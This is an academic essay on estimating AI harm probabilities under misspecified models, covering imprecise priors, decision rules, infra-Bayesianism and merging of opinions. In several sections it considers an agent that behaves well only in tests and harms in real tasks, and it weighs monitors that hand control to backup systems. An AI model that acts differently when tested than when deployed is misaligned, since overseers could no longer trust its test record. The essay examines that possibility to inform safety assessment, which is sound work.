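*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) uses "model-land" for the hypothetical world in which a model's assumptions hold and its probabilities are valid. It calls an important event that the model cannot produce a "Big Surprise". For example, many Western central banks used economic models with no financial sector, so those models may have been unable to produce a banking collapse like that of 2007–08. After a Big Surprise, updating the old forecast is not enough, because all its probabilities depended on assumptions that were wrong.

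A nearly correct model may not give nearly correct forecasts. In the butterfly effect, a tiny error in the starting conditions grows until the forecast is badly wrong. Forecasters can allow for this by running the model from many slightly different starting points. Thompson and Smith describe a "Hawkmoth Effect", in which the tiny error is in the model's equations. Varying the starting points doesn't help with this, because every run uses the same wrong equations.

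"Escape from Model-Land" describes two ways to get from a model's results to conclusions about the real world. In "weather-like" tasks, forecasters can compare thousands of predictions with what happened. In "climate-like" tasks, the outcome comes too late or only once, so experts have to judge how far to trust the model. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in 2013. Its climate models gave a 90% range for the global temperature in 2100, but its experts judged that the true value had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside that range, which raised the chance of an outcome outside it from 10% to about 33%.

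A developer might have excellent evidence for how often an AI agent makes routine mistakes and almost none for the probability that it will contribute to an unprecedented catastrophe, even if the same software produced both figures. The mistake rate can be checked repeatedly against outcomes, like a weather forecast, at least while the agent's work stays the same. The catastrophe estimate is more like a long-range climate projection, because there are no comparable outcomes to check it against.

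### Can anyone estimate the missing terms?

The climate panel's adjustment and the formula for flawed arguments both require someone to estimate how likely the model is to be wrong, which no model can do for itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that anyone can make such an estimate for human extinction caused by AI. Insurers can estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no similar past extinctions to use. Astronomers can combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk of large ones, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and governance. Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only offer a personal judgement.

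Personal judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median for forecasters with strong records was 0.38%. Track records can't show who is right about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better, even under a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

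They object to using high estimates to justify restrictions on AI, but the objection applies equally to using low estimates to justify approval. It also limits the formula for flawed arguments. Rough guesses are enough to show that one in a billion is too confident, but not to certify one in a million instead, because that figure is just the product of two guesses. The objection is much weaker for routine harms, where an agent's earlier tasks provide similar cases.

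Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, wants forecasters to report their ignorance separately from their probabilities. Suppose we have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a star on one side in six, but up to four sides in six could have one. A single probability, perhaps one in three, hides the gap between those two figures. Likewise, someone who gives a 25% probability of catastrophe might have strong evidence for and against it, or hardly any evidence. Reporting both figures resembles reporting the interval from a set of priors, though Lohn warns that the two figures are not always bounds on a probability. The die is also an easy case, since we know it has six sides.

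### What Bayes' rule learns when the truth is missing

In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved that, under certain conditions, when the model is misspecified and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average amount per observation by which the log probability of the data is higher under the truth than under the theory.

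The closest theory overall may be badly wrong about harm. Suppose an agent causes harm in one task in a million, and half its tasks take more than an hour. An assessor has two theories, both slightly wrong:

| Theory | Tasks over an hour | Probability of harm per task | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about harm | 51% | 1 in a million | 0.0002 |
| Right about duration | 50% | 1 in a billion | 0.000006 |

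An error of one percentage point about duration counts against a theory over 30 times as much as underestimating harm a thousandfold, because the data contain plenty of information about duration and hardly any about harm. If the two theories start out equally probable, then after 100,000 tasks the odds will typically be several hundred million to one in favour of the one that underestimates harm.

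*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but the effect of a wrong model generally doesn't. A wrong model also makes the posterior misstate the uncertainty. Suppose an agent's tasks come in spells of 10,000. In 99% of spells the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and in the other 1%, during a crisis, it is 1 in 100. An assessor who assumes a constant rate will see about 1,100 failures in ten million tasks and conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is between 1.04 and 1.17 in 10,000. Those tasks would include ten crisis spells on average, but there could easily have been 7 or 13, which would have given a rate of about 0.8 or 1.4 in 10,000. During a crisis, the true rate is about 90 times the estimate.

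One repair Jewson reviews gives the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power below 1. With a power of 0.1, 10,000 clean tasks count as only 1,000, so under a uniform prior the probability of harm on the next task is 1 in 1,002 instead of 1 in 10,002. This reduces overconfidence but does not add the missing theory.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a worse case, a classification problem due to Grünwald and Langford in which the posterior keeps most of its weight on bad models for ever, although the bad model it favours keeps changing. In another, from *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), an arbitrarily small misspecification abruptly changes a learner's long-run beliefs, even though the set of best-fitting theories stays the same.

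### Why more priors don't supply the missing theory

Using a set of priors protects against giving the included theories the wrong weights, but not against leaving a theory out. When a critic could redistribute part of the uniform prior over constant failure rates, increasing that part from 10% to 90% of the prior less than doubled the highest probability of harm. Adding one new theory, that the agent behaves well only in tests, multiplied that probability by about 200.

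Including every conceivable theory would make the interval uninformative, so one compromise is to add only theories close to those already on the list. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) has separate parameters for uncertainty about which theory is right and for the concern that none is. It addresses that concern by taking the worst case over all distributions within a chosen divergence of the original.

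Suppose we allow the model in the running example to be wrong by a divergence of 0.0001 per task. An error that small is hard to detect, because 10,000 tasks would typically shift the odds against the model by a factor of less than three. The optimist's probability of harm then rises from 1 in 900 million to about 1 in 83,000, and the uniform prior's rises from 1 in 10,002 to about 1 in 3,700. The allowance removes most of the disagreement, but someone has to choose its size. It also doesn't cover an agent that changes its behaviour after testing. For example, an agent that began causing harm in one task out of ten would diverge from the original distribution thousands of times more than the allowance permits.

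### How advocates of guarantees reply

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that a guarantee can account for the model's unreliability. Their lower bound is (1 − ε)^n, where n is the number of steps and ε is the highest chance that the model goes wrong at any step after being right until then. The bound falls as n grows, and it falls faster when ε is larger.

| Number of steps | Assurance if ε is 1 in 10,000 | Assurance if ε is 1 in a million |
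|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 90% |

The formula counts every model error as harmful, so an assurance of 37% does not mean a 63% chance of harm. If a model that has gone wrong leads to harm in only 1 of 1,000 cases, the risk of harm over 10,000 steps is about 1 in 1,600.

The figure also depends on how errors are related. Suppose we know only that each of the 10,000 steps has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a model error. If a single hidden fault makes the model wrong at every step or at none, the chance of an error-free run is 99.99%. If exactly one step, chosen at random, goes wrong in every run, the chance is zero. So including model error in the bound requires judging how errors are related as well as how often they occur.

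Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then it must be possible to model the world accurately. This is a good reply to the objection that the world is too chaotic to model at all. But people may still be unable to build or check such a model before the dangerous AI exists. An AI can also cause harm by accident, without predicting anything well.

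Their most general reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a strong argument against replacing guarantees with testing alone, since testing has hidden assumptions too. But it doesn't justify taking the number a model produces at face value. Thompson and Smith observe that doing so amounts to judging that the model is perfect.

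Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe paper, adds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Ammann thinks we could show that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, without simulating a whole body. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann considers the approach suitable for electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

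Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system when they diverge. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. He also considers it absurd to claim that useful conservative models are feasible for the systems that matter most.

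The table suggests that monitoring is useful even with a guarantee. If a monitor caught 99% of model errors before they could do harm, it would reduce the effective ε from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, and raise the assurance over 10,000 steps from 37% to 99%. But the 99% catch rate would have to hold for errors nobody has foreseen, and tests with known errors can't establish that.

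## Is it incoherent to act on an interval?

An assessor who reports an interval still needs a rule for turning it into a decision. There are several competing rules, and some philosophers argue that all of them lead to foolish choices.

### Four rules and one decision

Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* sets out the main rules for choosing between options given a set of priors. Each rule starts from the expected value of every option under every prior in the set.

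- Under the worst-case rule, an option is permissible if no alternative has a higher lowest expected value.
- Under E-admissibility, which Levi proposed, an option is permissible if at least one prior in the set ranks it first or joint first.
- Under maximality, an option is permissible unless some single alternative beats it under every prior.
- Under interval dominance, an option is permissible unless its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some alternative.

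Suppose a company and its rivals have all licensed the same AI agent. If the agent is sound, the companies that deploy it will win customers. If it is seriously flawed, they will lose customers to any company that waited. The company puts the probability of a serious flaw between 20% and 80%. Gains are in millions of dollars.

| Option | Gain if sound | Gain if flawed | Expected gain | Rules that permit it |
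|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 | 0 | 2 to 8 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 2 to 8 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| Run a small pilot | 4 | 4 | 4 | Worst-case rule, maximality, interval dominance |
| Deploy now with worthless insurance | 9 | −1 | 1 to 7 | Interval dominance |
| Sell the licence | 3 | 3 | 3 | None |

The pilot is the only option that the worst-case rule permits, but nobody with a single prior would choose it, because either deploying or waiting has an expected gain of at least $5 million whatever the probability of a flaw. Maximality also permits the pilot, since neither alternative beats it under every prior. Deploying is worse than the pilot if a flaw is likely, and waiting is worse if a flaw is unlikely.

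Interval dominance is too weak to be a complete guide. It permits buying the worthless insurance, although deploying without it is $1 million better in every case. Chandler proves that the other three rules never permit an option when another is better in every case.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule for acting on a set of priors is acceptable. The argument uses two bets on some claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. A bookmaker offers you Bet A and, after you decide, Bet B. You know in advance that you will be offered both, you learn nothing about H in between, and you care only about money. Taking both bets gains $5 whether or not H is true, so refusing both gives up a certain $5.

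Someone with a single probability for H has no reason to refuse both bets. Bet A has a positive expected value if the probability is below 60%, and Bet B has one if it is above 40%. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions.

Suppose your probability for H runs from 10% to 80%. The expected value of Bet A ranges from a loss of $5 to a gain of $12.50, and Bet B's ranges from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If we consider each bet on its own, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance all permit you to refuse it, and the worst-case rule requires you to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Peter Hammond raised a very similar problem for Levi's rule in 1988.

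Elga also argues against the obvious repairs. Betting as if your probability were the midpoint of the interval, 45%, would lead you to take both bets, but it would also commit you to paying exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. It is hard to see how evidence too vague to support an exact probability could support an exact price.

Another repair is to drop the priors that conflict with the choice you just made. After refusing Bet A, you would keep only probabilities of at least 60% and therefore accept Bet B. Elga objects that, by the same logic, putting on a raincoat should make you more confident that it will rain, even though your choice of coat is no evidence about the weather.

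The whole case rests on the premise that a rational person would never refuse both bets. Elga finds this obvious but admits he has no further argument for it.

### The same problem for a regulator

In an invented version for a regulator, two companies want AI agents to manage reservoirs in neighbouring valleys. Agent A keeps the water low to prevent floods, and Agent B keeps it high in case of drought. In a dry summer, Agent A costs its valley $10 million and Agent B saves its valley $15 million. In a wet summer, Agent A saves its valley $15 million and Agent B costs its valley $10 million.

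The probability of a dry summer is between 10% and 80%, and the regulator approves an agent only if the upper probability of a net loss is at most 30%. That upper probability is 80% for Agent A and 90% for Agent B, so the regulator refuses both, and the region gives up a guaranteed gain of $5 million.

A regulator with a single prior can make the same mistake. If the probability of a dry summer were exactly 50%, each agent would have a 50% chance of a net loss, and the 30% limit would still exclude both. To be sure of approving at least one agent, the regulator would have to drop the limit and compare expected gains. A limit on the probability of harm, applied to one system at a time, ignores benefits and offsetting risks whether or not the probabilities are exact.

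The regulator may also have a good reason to refuse. The region gains $5 million, but with both agents at work, one of the valleys is certain to lose $10 million. In Elga's example, the same person takes both bets, so a win on one offsets a loss on the other. A regulator who has to protect each valley can't always offset losses in this way, particularly if the harm is to people's lives.

### Looking ahead

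Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the worst-case rule against Elga, and Chandler does so independently. Their point is that someone who knows that Bet B is coming shouldn't judge Bet A on its own. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works out the lowest expected value of each combination for an interval of 10% to 80%:

| | Then take Bet B | Then refuse Bet B |
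|---|---|---|
| After taking Bet A | $5 | −$5 |
| After refusing Bet A | −$7.50 | $0 |

Under the worst-case rule, you will take Bet B if you took Bet A and refuse it if you refused Bet A. You can work this out in advance, so your first choice is between a sure $5 and nothing. You therefore take Bet A and then Bet B.

Chandler proves that this works for every interval. If the lowest probability of H is above 40%, Bet B has a positive expected value under every prior, so you will take Bet B even if you refuse Bet A. If the lowest probability is 40% or less, refusing Bet A doesn't guarantee you any gain, while taking it guarantees at least $5. The proof assumes you are certain you will follow the rule later, remember what you did, and keep the same beliefs about H. Elga accepted in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that the original argument doesn't work against the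 worst-case rule.

The other three rules still allow you to lose the $5, even if you look ahead. Suppose the set contains only two priors, one certain that H is true and one certain that it is false. Whatever you do about Bet A, E-admissibility will let you either take or refuse Bet B, so you might think you are equally likely to do either. Under the prior that is certain of H, refusing Bet A then has an expected value of $7.50 and taking it has an expected loss of $2.50, so that prior supports refusing. When Bet B is offered, the other prior supports refusing that too, and you lose the $5. Maximality and interval dominance permit everything that E-admissibility does, so they also allow this loss.

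Mahtani doubts that looking ahead helps real people, even if they use the worst-case rule. Someone with vague beliefs about rain will gladly pay 1 cent for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and will refuse to pay 99 cents. At 45 cents, they may decide on a whim and could easily have decided the other way. Once they have refused Bet A, Bet B amounts to 25 such tickets at 40 cents each, well within the range where their behaviour is unstable. They therefore can't predict what they will do about Bet B, so they can't begin the reasoning from the table.

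This is a good objection to the worst-case rule as an account of how people with vague beliefs behave. It is much weaker against a regulator who publishes the set of priors and the rule, because anyone can then calculate the regulator's next decision.

A regulator is more likely to have trouble with the assumption that both offers are known in advance. *Combining Bets* (2008), a blog post that discusses the same stakes, covers the case where you don't know the second bet is coming. Under the worst-case rule, you would refuse Bet A because you expected no other offer, and then refuse Bet B because Bet A was no longer available. Someone with a single prior would still take at least one of them. If the application for the second reservoir arrives a year after the regulator refused the first, looking ahead doesn't help, and the regulator would have to reopen the first case and consider the two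 agents together.

### Sticking to one prior

*A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley 2019) compares three other replies, which make the second choice depend on the first. Sarah Moss proposes that a person with a set of priors "identifies with" one prior at a time and acts on it. People can change which prior they identify with, but they do so rarely, and not between two bets offered moments apart. Since no single prior supports refusing both bets, they never refuse both.

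Under Rohan Sud's rule, you must avoid any choice that could start a sequence that no prior supports, so you must take Bet A. Susanna Rinard holds that it is indeterminate whether you may refuse Bet A, and also indeterminate whether you may refuse Bet B, but that you definitely may not refuse both.

Elga has a general objection to rules that look back at earlier choices. Sally, who cares only about money, might be considering Bet B after refusing Bet A, or without ever having been offered Bet A. Taking Bet B would have the same consequences for her in both situations, and so would refusing it. Elga concludes that rationality can't forbid her to refuse Bet B in one situation while allowing it in the other. Philosophers such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen disagree, because people who keep to their plans sometimes do better by their own standards than people who reconsider at every step.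 A regulator, unlike Sally, also has reasons to care about its past decisions, since companies plan around them.

Bradley's own objection comes from an experiment Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, because they know the chance of red is one in three. But they also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue", because they know the chance of "not red" is two in three.

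No single prior supports both preferences, because preferring red to blue requires a probability of blue below one third, while preferring "not red" to "not blue" requires one above it. The worst-case rule supports both because the lowest probability of winning is higher for red (one third) than for blue (zero), and higher for "not red" (two thirds) than for "not blue" (one third).

In Bradley's version, someone makes the two choices one after the other, about two separate draws from the urn. The proposals of Moss, Sud and Rinard require the two choices to make sense under one prior. This is why they succeed with Elga's bets, but also why they cannot support the usual preferences here. A tie at exactly one third doesn't help, because slightly raising the prize for blue would break it, while people who dislike unknown odds would still choose red.

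This matters because one of the main reasons for using sets of priors is to treat known and unknown risks differently. The worst-case rule with foresight passes both tests, but Bradley criticises it for ranking every option, when sets of priors were supposed to let people suspend judgement. That is a reasonable complaint about a theory of rational belief, but a regulator eventually has to decide on an application.

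### Allowing the loss

One can also accept that a rational person might refuse both bets, as Levi does. He thinks nobody has to use the same prior for two separate decisions when several are permissible. Bradley describes a similar argument, made with Katie Steele, that a good rule must never force people into a sure loss but needn't make such a loss impossible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that people can rank any two goods. Suppose you can't rank a job in Paris against a job in London, even if the Paris job comes with a small bonus. You might trade the Paris job with the bonus for the London job, then trade the London job for the Paris job without the bonus. Each trade seems permissible, yet you end up worse off. Most people would not conclude from this that they must have had an exact ranking.

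*Combining Bets* takes a position between Levi's and Elga's. It argues that it may be rational to turn down either bet alone, but it is irrational to turn down both when they are offered together.

These replies are easier to accept for an individual than for a public body. If a rule permits the right outcome but doesn't require it, one official could refuse Agent A and another could refuse Agent B. The region would then lose its $5 million, and no court or auditor could call either decision wrong.

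### Keeping to a plan after learning something

In Elga's example, you learn nothing new between the two choices. A further difficulty arises when you do. Suppose someone draws a marble from Ellsberg's urn and tells you whether it is yellow. If it is, you win $1. If it isn't, you must bet on red or blue, and you win $1 if you are right.

Before the draw, the worst-case rule favours a plan to bet on blue. You would then win on blue or yellow, which has a probability of exactly two thirds. A plan to bet on red would win on red or yellow, which might have a probability as low as one third.

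Now you learn that the marble is not yellow, and you update every prior by Bayes' rule. The probability of red is now between one third and 1, and the probability of blue is between zero and two thirds. The worst-case rule now favours red, so you abandon your plan, even though you allowed for this news when you made it.

In *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued that such behaviour counts against the whole approach. If Ellsberg's choices are rational, they said, it can also be rational to let sunk costs affect a decision or to avoid information, which most economists would consider absurd. In the urn example, someone who foresaw changing their mind would prefer not to hear about the marble before betting.

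In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi answers that such behaviour results from basic trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown. Information is useful, but so is committing to a good plan, and someone who can't commit may lose more from changing their mind than they gain from the information. Nehring goes further, arguing that someone who wants choices that hold up under many priors may legitimately violate the usual standards of consistency, because what counts as a robust choice depends on the context.

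In practice, a regulator needs to be able to bind itself to its plans. If it announces that it will extend a trial after certain results, but its own decision rule would require it to stop once those results came in, companies can't rely on the announcement. The regulator could bind itself by law or update its beliefs in a way that keeps it to the plan.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, uses the second method. Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, wanted a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses can't include a complete and correct description of the world.

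Each hypothesis in the theory is a set of probability distributions, and it may describe only some features of the world. In the running example, one hypothesis could be that the failure rate on any task is at most 1 in 1,000, however it varies below that level. This covers an agent whose failure rate drifts within that limit, which a list of constant rates does not. It still excludes the earlier theory that the agent is harmless only in tests.

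An infra-Bayesian agent follows the worst-case rule but updates differently from an agent that applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately. For each prior, it keeps the probabilities of what can still happen, without rescaling them to add up to 1, and the expected value of what it would have received in the cases that the evidence has ruled out.

In the urn example, suppose a prior assigns yellow a probability of *y*. After learning that the marble isn't yellow, the agent values a bet on red at 1/3 + *y*, where the *y* comes from the dollar it would have won on yellow. This can be as low as 1/3. It values a bet on blue at (2/3 − *y*) + *y*, which is always 2/3. The agent therefore bets on blue, as planned.

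The agent keeps to its plan because it still takes into account a prize it can no longer win. If yellow had paid nothing, the bet on red would be worth one third and the bet on blue might be worth nothing, so the agent would have chosen red. Critics such as Al-Najjar and Weinstein could fairly say that this replaces one oddity with another. But the dependence on lost prizes makes the later choice agree with the plan that was best at the start.

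A theory of learning also has to show that agents who follow it learn. The usual measure is regret, the total amount an agent loses over many rounds compared with what it could have achieved with the right knowledge. For Kosoy's agents, that benchmark is the result they could have guaranteed had they known from the start which set of distributions was correct. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy proved bounds on this regret even when an opponent chooses a distribution from the correct set in each round, based on everything that has happened so far. The upper and lower bounds don't match exactly, but they are close enough to determine for which problems regret grows like the number of rounds raised to a power less than one.

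Suppose regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, total regret would be about 100 units, or 0.01 per round, and the average would keep falling. Such a bound is a strong answer to the objection that agents with sets of priors cannot learn or act consistently. It is limited as a safety guarantee, because it doesn't address how much computing the method would need and a low average allows for a few very bad rounds. An agent has to survive its mistakes to learn from them, so these bounds suit recoverable errors better than catastrophes.

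### Can an interval be accurate?

A separate objection concerns accuracy rather than bets or plans. Statisticians often grade probability forecasts with the Brier score. For a single event, this is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes that the probability of rain is 30% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 30% and 0.25 from reporting 50%. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters always expect the best score from reporting exactly what they believe.

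According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in 2012 that a scoring rule that gives a single number can't be strictly proper for imprecise probabilities. Miriam Schoenfield presented a simpler version in 2017.

The difficulty appears when we try to grade a forecast of 10% to 80%. If we average the Brier scores of the two ends, the forecast gets 0.425 if the event happens and 0.325 if it doesn't. A forecast of 45%, the midpoint, gets about 0.30 and 0.20. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster graded this way has no reason to report the interval.

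A more generous method would grade the interval by whichever end turned out closer to the truth, giving scores of 0.04 and 0.01. But someone who believes the probability is exactly 50% expects a score of 0.25 from saying so, and would also do better to report the interval. An interval from 0 to 100% would get a perfect score every time.

Under any reasonable scoring rule for forecasts of a single event, either an interval scores so poorly that some single number does at least as well whatever happens, or it scores well enough that some people with exact beliefs expect to gain by reporting an interval they don't believe.

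Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler have responded by weakening strict propriety to a standard that scores for intervals can meet. Ben Levinstein suggests that the problem affects only people who definitely hold an imprecise belief, not those for whom it is indeterminate which exact belief they hold. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), Singh, Chau and Muandet let the decision-maker tell the forecaster how it will turn a set of probabilities into a decision, for example by averaging them or using the worst case. They show that choosing among such methods at random can make honestly reporting the whole set the best strategy. This avoids the earlier result because the score no longer depends only on the forecast and the outcome.

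The objection matters most for how a regulator rewards its assessors. Assessors paid by a strict score will give single numbers, while those paid by a lenient one will give intervals too wide to be informative. Accuracy scores are also a poor way to settle disputes about rare harms. After a task that causes no harm, the Brier scores for forecasts of 1 in 10,002 and 1 in 900 million differ by only about one in 100 million.

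### One decision and many

Most of these difficulties disappear for a certifier who makes a single accept-or-reject decision. When Salako and Muhammad apply the worst-case rule to certification, the value of accepting the software is the unknown probability that it will handle the next *m* tasks without failure. The value of rejecting it is the lowest such probability the certifier would tolerate. The certifier accepts only if the worst posterior estimate is at least that high.

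When one of two options has a fixed value, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance always agree. They require approval if the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the limit, and rejection if the whole interval is on the other side. If the limit falls inside the interval, some priors in the set support approval and others don't, and the three rules permit either choice. The worst-case rule differs only in this last case, where it requires rejection.

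In the earlier example with 10% of the uniform prior left open, all four rules approve the agent if the limit is 1 in 1,000. If the limit is 1 in a million, which falls inside the interval, the worst-case rule rejects the agent and the others leave the decision open. Elga's argument doesn't apply to either decision because there is no second bet, and no later choice could conflict with a plan.

The problems return when a certifier judges several systems whose risks depend on the same unknown facts. In the reservoir example, the regulator refused Agent A because of a prior that puts the probability of a dry summer at 80%, and Agent B because of one that puts it at 10%. Each refusal was cautious, but no single prior supports both figures. The same thing happens in conservative Bayesian inference, because the worst prior changes with the claim under review. Each certificate in a series can therefore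 be conservative even if the series as a whole is not the best cautious policy.

Adding up the separate bounds doesn't solve this. The upper probabilities of a loss are 80% and 90%, which add up to a bound of 1.7 expected losses per summer, but exactly one of the two valleys has a loss every summer. To find the true range for the pair, the regulator has to calculate the combined result under each prior and then look for the worst.

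This problem often arises when a guardrail checks an agent's actions one at a time. Suppose a trading agent wants to buy oil at a fixed price and sell the same amount to a customer at a slightly higher one. The purchase alone could lose a lot of money if the price falls, and the sale alone could lose a lot if it rises, but together they lock in a profit. A guardrail that applies the worst-case rule to each order separately would block both. It could allow the purchase because it would later allow the sale, but the agent might never place the second order. It would be safer for the agent to submit both orders as one action that the trading system carries out completely or not at all. This works only if the designers know which actions belong together.

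## Does evidence settle disputes about the prior?

Most of the trouble with acting on an interval would disappear if the interval shrank to a point. Many Bayesians expect this to happen as evidence accumulates. They accept very different starting priors because they think shared data will eventually bring people's beliefs together. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that this happens under certain conditions.

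### Merging of opinions

Suppose two people, with probabilities P and Q, watch the same endless stream of observations and update by Bayes' rule. Their disagreement at any moment is the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same future event, however far off.

The theorem's condition is that Q gives probability zero to every event to which P gives probability zero. The person who holds Q must then be certain that d will shrink to zero. If the condition holds in both directions, both people must be certain of it. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in “Merging of Opinions” and “Rational Learning”*, describe the two-way condition as agreement on which events are possible. The two people may still disagree by any amount about how probable those events are.

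The proof follows the ratio Z_n, which is the probability Q gave to the first n observations divided by the probability P gave to them. Under the theorem's condition, the holder of Q is certain that this ratio settles at some positive number Z. The disagreement after n observations is

d_n = E(|Z − Z_n|) / (2Z_n),

where E is the average under P, given the data so far. If the two people still disagreed strongly about some future event, learning whether it happened would move the ratio again. Once the ratio has nearly stopped moving, no such event is left.

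The theorem doesn't establish how quickly opinions merge. In a simulation from QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, one person starts out putting the chance of heads at 11% and another at 89%, and both then watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip are about one percentage point apart, but they still differ by 23 points on the probability of some long-run event, such as the share of heads settling below a certain figure.

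The lecture also simulates 80 coins whose biases come from the prior of the person who expected few heads. On average, d is 0.49 after 500 flips and 0.30 after 2,000. It falls most slowly for coins that land heads fewer than four times in 1,000 flips, because the person who started at 89% gave such coins almost no weight. A dispute about rare harms is likely to be slow to settle for the same reason.

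### How a clean record can keep people apart

In the running example, the optimist and the holder of the uniform prior disagree about what is possible, since only the optimist assigns any probability to the agent never causing harm. The holder of the uniform prior is therefore certain that the agent will eventually cause harm and that the two will then agree. The optimist gives this a probability of only 10%.

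Clean tasks meanwhile drive the two apart, because they raise the optimist's 90% towards certainty and leave the other person's zero where it is.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, prove that under a weaker condition than Blackwell and Dubins's, a person must be certain that opinions will either merge or polarise, but may not know which. They also deny that rationality requires people to agree on what is possible. When a quantity can take any value in a continuous range, every prior must give probability zero to some outcomes that could happen, and no principle determines which other priors it must match.

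After n tasks without a harmful act, the uniform prior gives a 50% chance of at least one in the next n, and the Jeffreys prior gives about 29%. This gap is the same whether n is 10,000 or 10 billion, so an unbroken clean record never closes it. The gap persists even though the two priors agree on what is possible, which makes the people who hold them both certain that their forecasts will merge.

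This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem allows exceptions with probability zero, and both priors give an endless clean record a probability of zero. Yet that is exactly the record a developer hopes to produce. The philosopher John Earman complained that the words "almost surely" can be used to hide unpleasant facts.

Two people's forecasts can also merge and still be wrong if both people leave out the true theory.

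### Theories that tests cannot separate

Tests can't change the relative probability of two theories that make the same predictions about every test. (This is why the theorem of Bengio and colleagues about the posterior settling on the truth excludes such pairs.) One such pair is the theory that the agent is always harmless and the theory that it is harmless only in tests, since both make a clean test record certain. We will call the second the tests-only theory and use the version in which the agent causes harm in every real task.

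Suppose an assessor gives the tests-only theory a prior weight of 10%. The table shows its posterior weight for three ways of distributing the other 90%.

| Clean tests | Rest uniform over constant failure rates | Rest split equally between uniform and always harmless | Rest on always harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 55% | 17% | 10% |
| 100 | 92% | 18% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | 18% | 10% |
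| 10,000 | 99.9% | 18% | 10% |

In the last row of the first column, the tests-only theory keeps its full weight of 0.1. The uniform part gave the record a probability of 1 in 10,001, so its weight falls from 0.9 to about 0.00009. Dividing 0.1 by the sum of the two weights gives 99.9%.

In general, clean tests shift weight from theories that allowed for failure to the two that predicted every result perfectly, without changing the ratio between those two. If the tests-only theory starts with weight s and the always-harmless theory with weight h, the posterior weight of the tests-only theory approaches s/(s + h). Testing can't change this limit, because it depends only on the prior.

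The same tests can therefore alarm one person and reassure another. Before testing, the assessor in the first column puts the probability of harm on the first real task at 55%, and the optimist puts it at 5%. After 10,000 clean tests, the first assessor puts it at 99.9% and the optimist at 1 in 900 million. Nielsen and Stewart show that evidence moves two people's probabilities for an event in opposite directions when one thinks the evidence is more likely if the event will happen, and the other thinks the evidence is more likely if it won't.

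The 99.9% reflects the uniform prior rather than a discovery about the agent. A uniform prior makes a clean record very improbable, so observing one greatly raises the probability of any theory that predicted it. An assessor who takes the tests-only theory seriously should also assign a probability to the agent being harmless or nearly so, which brings the figure down from 99.9%.

Evidence doesn't bring the figure down to the levels that safety claims need. If the set of priors allows every ratio of s to h, the interval for the first real task runs from 0 to 1. If an assessor can defend the claims that s is at most 1% and h is at least 50%, the upper end falls to about 2%, which is still 20 times a limit of 1 in 1,000.

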